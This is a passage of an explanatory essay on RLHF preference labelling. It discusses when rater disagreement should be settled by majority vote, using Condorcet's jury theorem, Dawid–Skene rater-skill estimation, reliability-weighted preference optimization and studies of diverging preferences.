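# When to Settle Disagreement in AI Preference Labels by Majority Vote

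## What does a majority vote over preference labels do, and why is it disputed?

A preference label is one person's (a rater's) judgment of which of two AI responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that build chatbots collect these labels in large numbers and train their systems on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters often disagree. When several raters label the same item differently, developers usually use majority aggregation, which keeps the label that most raters gave and drops the others. For about a decade, a growing number of researchers have argued that a dropped label can be as sound as the one kept. Most of the dispute is about which questions have a single right answer, and whether counting raters is a good way to find it.

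### From two responses to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they have the model write two responses to a prompt and ask a rater to pick the better one. They use many thousands of these picks to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. In the last step, the first model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater looks at these later answers, so an error that the reward model learned from the labels can affect far more responses than the raters saw.

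Preference labels lose much information before anyone counts votes. Some early projects asked raters to rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers still cut the result down to a binary signal for training. He also points out that the chosen response is often incorrect, since it only has to be preferred to the alternative, and both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is false.

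To get from picks to scores, most reward models use a formula named after Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

Here A and B are the two responses, r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for them, and P is the probability that a judge prefers A. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1.39 for A gives 0.8, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both leaves P unchanged. In training, the developer adjusts the model to reduce a loss, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is large whenever the model scores the rejected response higher.

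As Lambert presents it, the formula assigns each response one underlying strength and treats the observed choices as a noisy reflection of it. The standard method therefore assumes that one scale of quality applies to everyone and that departures from it are noise.

### One item, five raters

Suppose the prompt asks when the Berlin Wall fell. Response A gives 1989 in one plain sentence. Response B gives 1991, inside a confident paragraph about the end of East Germany. Four raters prefer A and one prefers B. The developer can record "A preferred" and forget the dissent, which produces a majority label (also called a hard label). Or the developer can store the proportion, 0.8 for A, as a soft label. The remaining option is to keep all five separate labels and train on each. Writing d for the gap r_A − r_B and P for logistic(d), the three treatments look like this:

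| Treatment | What goes into training | Loss on this item | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | one record for A | −log P | none: a wider gap always lowers the loss |
| Soft label | one record, 0.8 for A | −0.8 log P − 0.2 log(1 − P) | d ≈ 1.39, where P = 0.8 |
| Separate labels | four records for A, one for B | −4 log P − log(1 − P) | d ≈ 1.39, where P = 0.8 |

If a reward model has the gap at 1.39, widening it to 3 cuts the majority-label loss from 0.22 to 0.05 but raises the soft-label loss from 0.50 to 0.65. Under the majority label, only outside limits, such as the effect of training on other items or a short training run, stop the gap from growing.

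The last two rows have the same target because the separate-label loss is just five times the soft-label loss. This is a small case of a general result in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025): minimising the Bradley–Terry loss moves the model's win probabilities towards the win rates that human choices show in the data. A plain reward model, with one score per response and no record of who judged what, gains nothing from separate labels except extra weight for items with more raters. The benefit lies in what the developer can still do with them. With separate labels a team can look up the dissenter, see whether that person dissents constantly, or train a model that predicts each rater individually. A soft label rules that out, and a majority label also hides the margin, so that a 3–2 split looks the same as 5–0. (How much any of this changes the finished system is an empirical matter.)

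Many projects never take an explicit vote. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that RLHF settles disagreement between raters "only implicitly". Conflicting labels go into one pool, and the training loss averages them.

A target of 0.8 for the Berlin item describes these five raters exactly, but it is a poor guide to when the Wall fell, which was in 1989 regardless of how many people pick 1991. If the raters also split 4–1 over two responses to a prompt that Lambert uses, a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, 0.8 may be exactly what the developer wants to know. The labels are identical in the two cases, so a team cannot tell from the labels alone which case it is dealing with.

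### Error and valid disagreement

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates labels that differ for valid reasons from labels given for invalid ones. The first is valid disagreement, which researchers call "human label variation". The second is rater error, such as a slip of the mouse, a missed fact or a misread instruction.

Their study shows how hard it is to separate the two. Four raters labeled 500 pairs of statements according to whether the first statement made the second true, false or neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, each rater reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without names attached and marked whether each one made sense. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error when none of the raters who had given it still thought their own explanation made sense.

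In one item, the first statement said that little effort had gone into converting local people in Asia to Christianity despite the Jesuit presence there, and the second said that the Jesuit presence had helped to convert them. Four raters gave four "false" labels and one "true" label, with one rater giving both. On review, all four rejected the explanation for "true", including the rater who had written it. A majority vote would have chosen the right label and lost nothing of value.

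The result was less clear for another item, where the text said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and the raters had to judge the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two said that the text left this open, one said "true", and one said "false". The rater who chose "false" later withdrew the label, but two colleagues still found the explanation for it reasonable, so whether it was an error depends on whose judgment is used. The test can also miss factual errors, because a rater who sincerely believes that the Wall fell in 1991 will stand by that label a month later.

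Few teams can afford written explanations for every label. They usually have an agreement score instead, and raw percentages mislead because raters agree some of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, a score for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement, p_o, is the share of items on which the two raters gave the same label. The expected agreement, p_e, is the share on which they would match if each labelled at random but used each label as often as they actually did. For example, two raters check 100 responses for policy violations. Both mark 70 as fine and 10 as violations, and they disagree on the other 20, with each rater marking ten of those as fine. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater says "fine" 80% of the time, so expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If both raters had said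 "fine" only half the time, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The score doesn't show why raters agree or disagree. Two raters who remember the same wrong date will agree perfectly on the Berlin item, while a low score may come from carelessness or a real difference of view. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which handles more than two raters. It rose from 0.35 on their original labels to 0.50 after they removed labels whose explanations the raters themselves had rejected. Some of the low agreement was therefore due to error, but it took the second round of review to show this.

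### The quarrel over a single true label

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the theory behind the older practice to a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The model assumes that each item has one hidden true label and each rater has a personal pattern of errors, and it estimates both from the labels. Raters who keep departing from the inferred truth have less influence on the result. Majority voting is a cruder, related method that gives every rater equal weight. Both methods treat disagreement as evidence about the raters, never as evidence that the item has two good answers. Bachmann and colleagues connect this to what voting theorists call epistemic voting, in which ballots are fallible reports about a fact and the best counting rule depends on the kind of mistakes voters make.

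Objections to majority voting have accumulated since the mid-2010s. Xu and Jurgens name a 2015 paper by Aroyo and Welty as an early challenge to the idea that crowdsourced labels have a single truth. In 2021 Basile and colleagues attributed disagreement to differences between individuals, ambiguity in the material or the task, and inconsistency that comes with context, a list in which carelessness is at most one part. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues use Basile's phrase "perspectivist turn" for the whole movement and also present the moral case for it. They cite research in which merged labels disproportionately matched the views of white raters, and an interview study in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise. If a comment targets a community, a rater from that community may understand it better than four others who outvote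 them.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) adds experimental support. It compares a model that predicts each rater's judgment separately with one trained on merged labels. The first model did as well or better across seven yes-or-no classification tasks. The paper's argument is mainly about subjective tasks, such as detecting emotion, aggression and hate speech. The result shows that a developer can keep the minority label on such tasks without losing accuracy, but it is not evidence about labels for dates or computer code.

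Plank (2022), a critic of majority voting who gave the field the term "human label variation", accepts in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* that a majority label makes sense where raters highly agree, as on "What is the capital of Italy?" or whether a picture contains a bird. This concession is narrow, because a vote has little to settle where raters nearly all agree. It does not cover the harder items, which have one right answer but still split raters.

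Fleisig and colleagues go further and conclude that no clear set of tasks is free of subjectivity or disagreement. In one of their examples, an image classification study, people differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". That disagreement seems to come from the question, and a better instruction could fix it. Their conclusion is also about whole tasks, while a developer has to decide about individual items. A fact-checking task may include a few ambiguous questions alongside questions with one correct answer, such as when the Berlin Wall fell. Fleisig and colleagues themselves see promise in a form of quality control that plants clear-cut items, on which the designers assume nobody could reasonably disagree. Using such items means accepting that some labels are wrong.

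Another objection is that even if there is a single right answer, a majority vote may not find it. Xu and Jurgens warn that experts may be outnumbered on complex tasks. If only one rater in five knows the subject, a 4–1 vote can regularly discard the correct label.

The open question is which items should still be settled by majority vote. The September 2026 version of Lambert's book still lists as an open problem whether to treat rater disagreement as noise or as signal. Three kinds of item have the strongest claim to majority vote, and the following sections test each claim against evidence. Factual accuracy is the most obvious. The Berlin Wall fell in 1989 whatever raters think, but they may not know the year. Code either does what the prompt asked or doesn't, though a developer can often check by running it instead of asking raters. Clear policy violations have the weakest claim of the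 three. A written rule sets the standard, and a response that gives working instructions for a forbidden weapon breaks it on any reading. But someone has to decide which cases are clear, and raters can disagree about that too.

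## Why can a majority be more accurate than the people who vote, and what breaks this?

The best-known argument for trusting a majority on a question of fact comes from the Marquis de Condorcet. In 1785 he argued that a jury whose members are each right somewhat more often than wrong can be far more reliable than any one of them. The same arithmetic applies to raters who choose between two AI responses, but it rests on premises that preference labels often violate. How this affects the majority's accuracy depends on which premise fails.

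### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem has three premises:

- One of the two options is correct, whatever the voters think.
- Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, which is greater than one half.
- The voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter got the question wrong doesn't change the chance that another did.

If all three hold, every further pair of voters makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For an odd number of voters n, the chance of a correct majority is

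P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k voters that can be chosen from n. If three raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such raters, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. The effect reverses when each rater is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three raters and 31.7% with five.

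To see why extra voters help, suppose two more raters join the three. They can change the outcome only if the vote was 2–1 and both side with the minority. If each rater is 70% accurate, a 2–1 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single rater. The new raters overturn a correct majority in 6.3% of 2–1 votes (0.7 × 0.09) and an incorrect one in 14.7% (0.3 × 0.49), which raises accuracy on those votes by 8.4 points. Since 63% of items have 2–1 votes, going from three raters to five raises overall accuracy by 5.3 points.

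Recording only the majority label discards the margin, which indicates how likely the label is to be right. Under Condorcet's premises, a 3–2 vote among these raters is right 70% of the time, and a 5–0 vote is right 98.6% of the time.

The first premise is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the correct answer must not depend on who votes or how the group counts the votes. Dates and logical proofs meet this condition. A shared convention can too, if people settled it before the vote. By the same reasoning, a written content policy can supply a correct answer even though people made it up. A comparison between two responses can still fail the condition. If both responses give the wrong year for the fall of the Berlin Wall, a vote on which one has the right year has no correct outcome.

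### When raters make the same mistake

Keeping raters from seeing each other's labels doesn't make their errors independent, because two raters who have never met may still believe the same myth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several shared causes that push separate voters in the same direction: they see the same evidence, think with the same concepts, or work in the same noise and heat.

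Suppose 20% of the items are deceptive, perhaps because the wrong response repeats a popular misconception. Each rater is right on 30% of the deceptive items and on 80% of the others. Average accuracy is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70%, the same as before. But raters now tend to get the same items wrong. If one rater gets an item wrong, the chance that the item is deceptive rises from 20% to 47%, and the chance that the next rater gets it right falls from 70% to 57%.

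A majority vote of five raters is right on 94.2% of the ordinary items and 16.3% of the deceptive ones, or 78.6% overall. If the raters' errors were fully independent, the overall figure would be 83.7%. The table shows how accuracy changes with more raters.

| Raters | Independent errors, each rater 70% accurate | Independent errors, each rater 40% accurate | One item in five deceptive: all items | One item in five deceptive: deceptive items only |
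|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 76.0% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 78.6% | 16.3% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 26.7% | 80.4% | 9.9% |
| 13 | 93.8% | 22.9% | 80.7% | 6.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% |

With deceptive items included, accuracy peaks at 80.7% with 13 raters and then falls towards 80%, the share of items that are not deceptive. By that point accuracy on the ordinary items can barely improve, while each extra pair of raters still turns a few correct verdicts on deceptive items into wrong ones.

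A unanimous vote also becomes much weaker evidence. When errors are independent and raters are 70% accurate, a 5–0 vote is wrong about one time in 70. In the mixed set it is wrong about one time in nine, and nearly all of those errors are on deceptive items. A team that sends only split votes to an expert would miss these errors.

Sorting the items into deceptive and ordinary groups would restore independence, since the raters in this example err independently within each group. But they are right less than half the time on the deceptive items, so the competence premise would fail there instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension in the theorem. People are plausibly right more often than wrong across a broad range of questions, but errors are independent only within narrow classes of question, and in some of those classes most people are wrong.

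Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, attribute the problem to the evidence that jurors share. Jurors know about the crime only through this evidence, which may point to the wrong verdict, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene. If you know that the defendant is guilty and ten jurors have voted to acquit, the evidence is probably misleading, so you should expect the eleventh to acquit too. Voting removes only the jurors' individual mistakes in reading the evidence, so Dietrich and List prove that as such a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, meaning that an ideal observer would reach the right verdict from it.

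Raters are in much the same position, since they all see the same prompt, the same two responses and whatever they can find in a few minutes. If the first search result has the wrong date and most of them rely on it, hiring more raters who open the same page will not correct the error.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest theorem, under which large groups are fallible but still more accurate than small ones. It requires voters to be 70% accurate on at least as many questions as they are 30% accurate on, and the same for every other pair of accuracies equally far above and below 50%. The mixed set above violates this condition because it has items at 30% and none at 70%, which is why its accuracy can fall after 13 raters. If raters were 70% accurate on the ordinary items instead of 80%, the condition would hold. A single rater would then be right 62% of the time, and adding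 raters would steadily raise accuracy towards the same 80% ceiling.

Copying causes a similar loss. Suppose the labeling software shows raters an AI system's suggested answer, which is right 70% of the time. Each rater copies it with probability 0.4 and otherwise judges alone, also with 70% accuracy. When the suggestion is wrong, each rater is right only 0.6 × 70% = 42% of the time, so the majority in a large group will repeat the error. When the suggestion is right, the majority will endorse it. As the group grows, its accuracy therefore approaches 70%, no better than the suggestion alone. With raters this accurate, the majority starts to follow wrong suggestions once raters copy more than about 29% of the time, because 0.71 × 70% is just below one half.

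Discussion between raters is harder to assess because it makes their votes depend on each other, but can also give all of them evidence that only one had found. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation helps most when group members start with different sources. When raters share an error on an item, one rater who finds the primary source and shows it to the others helps more than another ten votes would.

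### Raters of unequal skill

Condorcet also assumed that all voters are equally likely to be right. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, with independent errors. A plain majority is correct when all three are right (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324), when the best rater and exactly one other are right (0.9 × 0.48 = 0.432), or when only the two weaker raters are right (0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036). The majority is therefore correct 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the best rater alone.

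The remedy is to give better raters more weight, and probability theory determines how much. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the correct response before anyone votes. If rater i is right with probability p_i, a vote for A is p_i/(1 − p_i) times as likely when A is correct as when B is. For the 90% rater this ratio is 9, and for a 60% rater it is 1.5. A vote for B has the inverse ratio. Because the errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

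odds that A is correct = (product of p_i/(1 − p_i) over A's voters) ÷ (product of p_i/(1 − p_i) over B's voters)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. A is the better bet when the weights of its voters add up to more than the weights of B's voters, where each rater's weight is

w_i = log(p_i/(1 − p_i))

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that no other way of counting such votes gives a higher chance of a correct decision. The weight is 2.20 for the 90% rater and 0.41 for each 60% rater. The two weaker raters can't outvote the strong one, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. It would take six 60% raters, all voting the other way, to outvote the 90% rater. A rater who guesses at random has a weight of zero. A rater who is right only 40% of the time has a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

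When raters' skills are close, weighting their votes makes no difference. If three raters are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, their weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. Any two raters outweigh the third, so the weighted vote always matches the plain majority, which is right 82.6% of the time. Whether weighting helps therefore depends on how much the raters differ in skill and whether the developer can identify the better ones.

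### Estimating skill without known answers

The Dawid–Skene model, introduced in the first section, estimates each rater's skill from the pattern of agreement between raters. This means it doesn't require the more obvious method of testing raters on items with known answers.

The three raters above show how this is possible. The 90% rater agrees with each 60% rater on 58% of items, since they are both right 54% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. The two weaker raters agree with each other on 52%. A developer who sees only these agreement rates can work backwards. If errors are independent and both responses are equally likely to be right, then for any two raters i and j

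2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

The left side is 0.16 for each pair that includes the strong rater and 0.04 for the remaining pair, so (2p_1 − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, which gives p_1 = 0.9. The equations also hold if the raters are right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time. Agreement rates alone can't rule this out, so the developer has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance.

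Real datasets have many raters, more than two possible labels, and raters who each see only some of the items. For these, Dawid and Skene's method alternates between guessing the answers and guessing the skills:

1. Start with a provisional answer for each item. The share of raters who chose each label is a common choice.
2. Treat those answers as if they were true and build a table for each rater, the confusion matrix, which records how often the rater gave label k when the answer was t. Estimate how common each answer is as well.
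3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every item. Multiply the frequency of the answer by the probability that each rater would have given the label they gave if it were correct, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

Suppose the raters' estimated accuracies are currently 90%, 60% and 60%, and the most accurate rater chooses A while the others choose B. The odds for A are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so step 3 gives A a probability of 0.8. In the next round of step 2, the item counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the most accurate rater and 0.2 of one for each of the others. Statisticians call this alternation between steps expectation–maximisation. Each round's estimates fit the observed labels at least as well as the last round's, but the process can settle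 on estimates that are not the best fit.

A confusion matrix can record which kinds of errors a rater makes, as well as overall accuracy. If one rater avoids commitment by calling many clear cases ties, the matrix will show this, and the method will learn to give that rater's ties little weight.

The method fails especially badly when raters share errors. Suppose the two 60% raters rely on the same unreliable website. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they now agree with each other on 90% of items because they are usually right or wrong together. Their agreement with the strong rater stays at 58%. The same equations now give an estimated accuracy of 59% for the strong rater and 95% for the two weak ones. Because the method assumes that raters err independently, it counts the weak raters' agreement as evidence of skill and lets them outvote the one person who knows the subject. A plain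 majority vote would make the same errors on these items, but it would not also give the expert a low score that could lead the company to stop hiring them.

*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (De-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) chose a plain majority over Dawid–Skene to combine labels from language models. Eleven models classified texts from four standard datasets, and the most frequent label was taken for each text. On clear-cut tasks, these labels closely matched the human reference labels, scoring up to 0.987 out of 1 for sorting encyclopedia summaries into 14 categories. The paper cites earlier studies in which plain voting beat more complex models when there were 10 to 20 raters, all fairly good. This fits the arithmetic above, because when raters have similar skill, the ideal weights are nearly equal and estimating them adds error.

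De-Marcos and colleagues measure each model's skill by its agreement with the majority, so a model that was alone in being right would get a low score. They do not treat agreement as proof of validity, and they recommend using models from different developers to reduce errors that the models share.

### Reliability scores in preference training

Two recent methods apply this approach to training language models. Both build on direct preference optimization (DPO) and related techniques, which train the language model directly to favour the preferred response in each pair, without a separate reward model.

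Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assign each rater a reliability η, the probability that a label from that rater matches an underlying error-free preference. Dawid and Skene compare raters with one another, whereas RE-PO compares each label with the current opinion of the model in training. If the model gives probability P to the preference that the rater expressed, the confidence in the label is

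w = Pη / (Pη + (1 − P)(1 − η))

At the start of training, the model barely favors either response, so P is near 0.5 and w is close to η. Suppose η is 0.9 and the model later gives the rater's choice only a 5% chance of being right. Then w falls to 0.32, and the training loss counts the label as 0.32 of a vote for the rater's choice and 0.68 of a vote against it. The model therefore learns mainly from the opposite of what the rater chose. The rater's reliability, η, is then updated to the average of w across all of that rater's labels.

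Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges a system's answers against reference answers. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, RE-PO raised DPO's length-corrected win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%. That gain came with a starting reliability of 0.9, and with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 the win rate was only about 31%. In some comparisons, a simpler technique that softens every label by the same amount did better than RE-PO.

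Those experiments treated all labels as if they came from one rater, because the data did not identify raters. To test the method on real disagreement, Cao and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human raters. RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3. In a separate check, they added known amounts of noise to labels and found that the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. This shows that the method can detect the kind of noise they added, but it is weaker evidence that the method can detect mistakes the raters and the model share. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust wrong labels.

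*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original Dawid–Skene procedure. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates a confusion matrix for each rater over three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It drops every pair whose most probable answer is a tie, then gives more weight in training to the remaining pairs on which reliable raters agree. With equally reliable raters, a 5–0 pair has only about 1.7 times the weight of a 3–2 pair.

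Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with training on unweighted votes, using two datasets, two language models, three training techniques and three benchmark scores. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results and slightly lowered the other four. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO, a variant of DPO that was unstable on one of the datasets. For DPO with Llama 3 on MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. The win rate was still 37.5% when they kept the reliability estimates but removed the extra weighting by agreement.

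Part of the benefit may come from leaving ties out of training. On MultiPref, RGPO classed 29% of pairs as ties, against 12% under a plain vote, and trained on none of them. Huang and colleagues also tried removing the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence, but this raised the win rate only to 36.1%. RGPO's estimates therefore seem to contain information that the raters' reported confidence does not.

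It is less clear whether a low reliability score reflects carelessness. Suppose two raters each match the inferred preference on 60% of items. One reads a fifth of the items properly and flips a coin for the rest. The other reads everything but prefers concise answers, and so disagrees with the majority on 40% of pairs. Both get the same reliability score. If the second rater picks a concise response that the model gives a 20% chance of being the right choice, RE-PO's formula turns that considered label into 0.27 of a vote for the concise response and 0.73 of a vote for the long one. Showing both raters the same items again would probably distinguish them, since only the second is likely to repeat the same choices, but neither method uses such a test.

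The published evidence doesn't resolve this. Cao and colleagues report that RE-PO lowers the scores of raters whose labels are "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences", which could describe either person. Some of the individual labels it rejected look like mistakes. In one case, the prompt asked only for a category number, but the preferred response followed the number with a long series of invented exercises, some with wrong answers. RE-PO estimated a probability of about 0.04 that this label was correct. Most requests for advice or creative writing don't include such a clear instruction to check a label against.

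Huang and colleagues found that the raters with the lowest scores on MultiPref had mostly labeled too few items for a stable estimate, so a low score there may reflect too little data rather than carelessness or unusual taste. Their other dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify raters, so they used each label's position in the record as a stand-in. The resulting scores therefore do not describe known people.

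Higher win rates also cannot show whose labels a system is ignoring, because an automatic judge with conventional tastes would reward it for ignoring careless raters and might equally reward it for ignoring people who like short answers. Huang and colleagues write that open-ended tasks rarely have a single correct response, and they present their "latent true preference" as a statistical summary of conflicting labels. On such tasks, a low score measures distance from that summary. It measures error only where a correct answer exists and raters' mistakes are mostly independent. A developer could reasonably run these methods on factual items alone, but neither paper reports doing this.

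### Majority rule without a correct answer

Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply when no option is correct, because p, the probability that a voter picks the correct option, is then undefined. Majority rule has a separate justification that doesn't require a correct option. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and breaks a tie in favour of an option as soon as one voter moves towards it.

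The two justifications can lead to different rules. In the example with raters who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the most accurate rule for a factual question is to follow the strongest rater even when the other two disagree. That violates May's requirement to treat voters alike. If the same three people are choosing between two poems, there is no correct answer, so letting one person overrule the other two needs a different justification.

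If four of five raters prefer the first poem, a developer who must pick one has a fair reason to pick it. The vote is evidence of what those five people like, and the fifth rater isn't mistaken. May's theorem also covers only the people who vote. A company that recruits all five raters from one city can count their votes equally and still know little about what its users elsewhere would choose.

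## How much of the disagreement in real preference data is error?

Condorcet's arithmetic describes how voting affects raters' mistakes, but it can't show how much of the disagreement in a dataset comes from mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this question in ordinary chatbot data in *Diverging Preferences*, and they conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual preferences and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise. Their study is the strongest evidence against majority aggregation as a default for overall preference. It is much weaker evidence about how often raters make mistakes, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement themselves by reading the response pairs that divided raters.

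### Two datasets with the dissent restored

Zhang and colleagues used only existing labels. They released the individual labels behind two datasets whose creators had published just the merged ones. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, so many are open-ended.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four raters judged each pair. They picked the better response or called a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. The study reports 189 raters, hired through the recruitment site Prolific, while Cao and colleagues counted 227.

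HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, from a pool of roughly 1,000 people in the United States. Raters scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues derived a preference from the difference in scores, counting one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. Having raters score responses instead of comparing them directly may itself affect how often they disagree.

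A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Raters on both sides had a significant preference in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. So in most of the diverging MultiPref pairs, raters on only one side had a significant preference.

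Agreement in the study was low, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268 on MultiPref and 0.389 on HelpSteer2. This version of kappa penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so "A is much better" against "B is much better" counts far more than "A is much better" against "A is slightly better".

Error alone could produce this much disagreement. Suppose every MultiPref pair had one right answer, and each of the four raters independently missed it 12% of the time. They would then be divided on about 40% of pairs, close to the observed 39%. A kappa of 0.268 would require an error rate of about 24% in the same model, though kappa also reflects ties and differences in strength of preference, which the model leaves out. Neither error rate is absurd for people working quickly through long chatbot answers. The evidence against this explanation therefore comes from what the researchers found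 when they read the divided pairs.

### What the raters seemed to disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then separately assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
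|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity, or how much expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal on grounds of capability | 4% | 4% |
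| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented content or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

Many of the examples don't look like anyone's mistake. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response was 356 words long while the other was 53. If two raters want the short answer and two want the long one, more facts about necklaces won't resolve their disagreement. Another user told the system to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt.

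The study concludes that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. This is a serious problem for a developer who treats every outvoted label as an error, because when annotators are asked for their overall preference, there is usually an understandable reason for the minority label.

### Where rater error could be hiding

The last row of the table records faults in the responses, though it is easy to misread as the rate of rater error. An earlier abstract of *Diverging Preferences* even called this class "Genuine Errors". Zhang and colleagues explain that such faults divide raters in two ways. Some raters don't notice the fault, which is rater error, while others notice it but give it a different weight, which isn't.

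The disagreement in their own example may or may not reflect a mistake. A user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A rater who preferred that response because it looked correct made a factual error, but a rater who saw the problem and still thought the alternative was worse did not. The 14% and 24% figures include both kinds of rater.

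Raters can miss facts in the other rows too. The example for capability refusals is a garbled sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n". One response called it impossible to evaluate, and the other proposed an interpretation. The obvious reading gives 20, so a rater who believed the sum had no answer was probably wrong.

The Berlin Wall item from the first section has one right answer, but it would fall under both errors and verbosity because the wrong response is also longer. Categories often overlap like this, which is why the percentages in each column add up to more than 160%. A team therefore can't subtract the 75% from 100% and treat the remainder as the maximum share of disagreement that error could explain.

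The study's procedure could not have caught a careless label. The researchers did not have raters review the explanations behind the labels, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, or show them the same pair twice to test their consistency. They planted no items with known answers, and inattention is not among the ten causes. If a rater clicks at random, the two responses will still differ in length or layout, and a researcher looking for a cause will find one in those differences.

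The study does not report how often the responses differ in length in pairs on which the raters agreed. If they differ as often as in pairs on which the raters disagreed, verbosity explains much less of the disagreement than the table suggests.

The three coders agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. This shows that informed readers can reach similar explanations for a disagreement, but those explanations could still be wrong. The samples were also small. If the table rests on 100 pairs per dataset, sampling error alone means that the true value could be anywhere from about 9% to 22% for the 14% figure, and from about 17% to 33% for the 24% figure.

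### The same disagreement treated as poor quality

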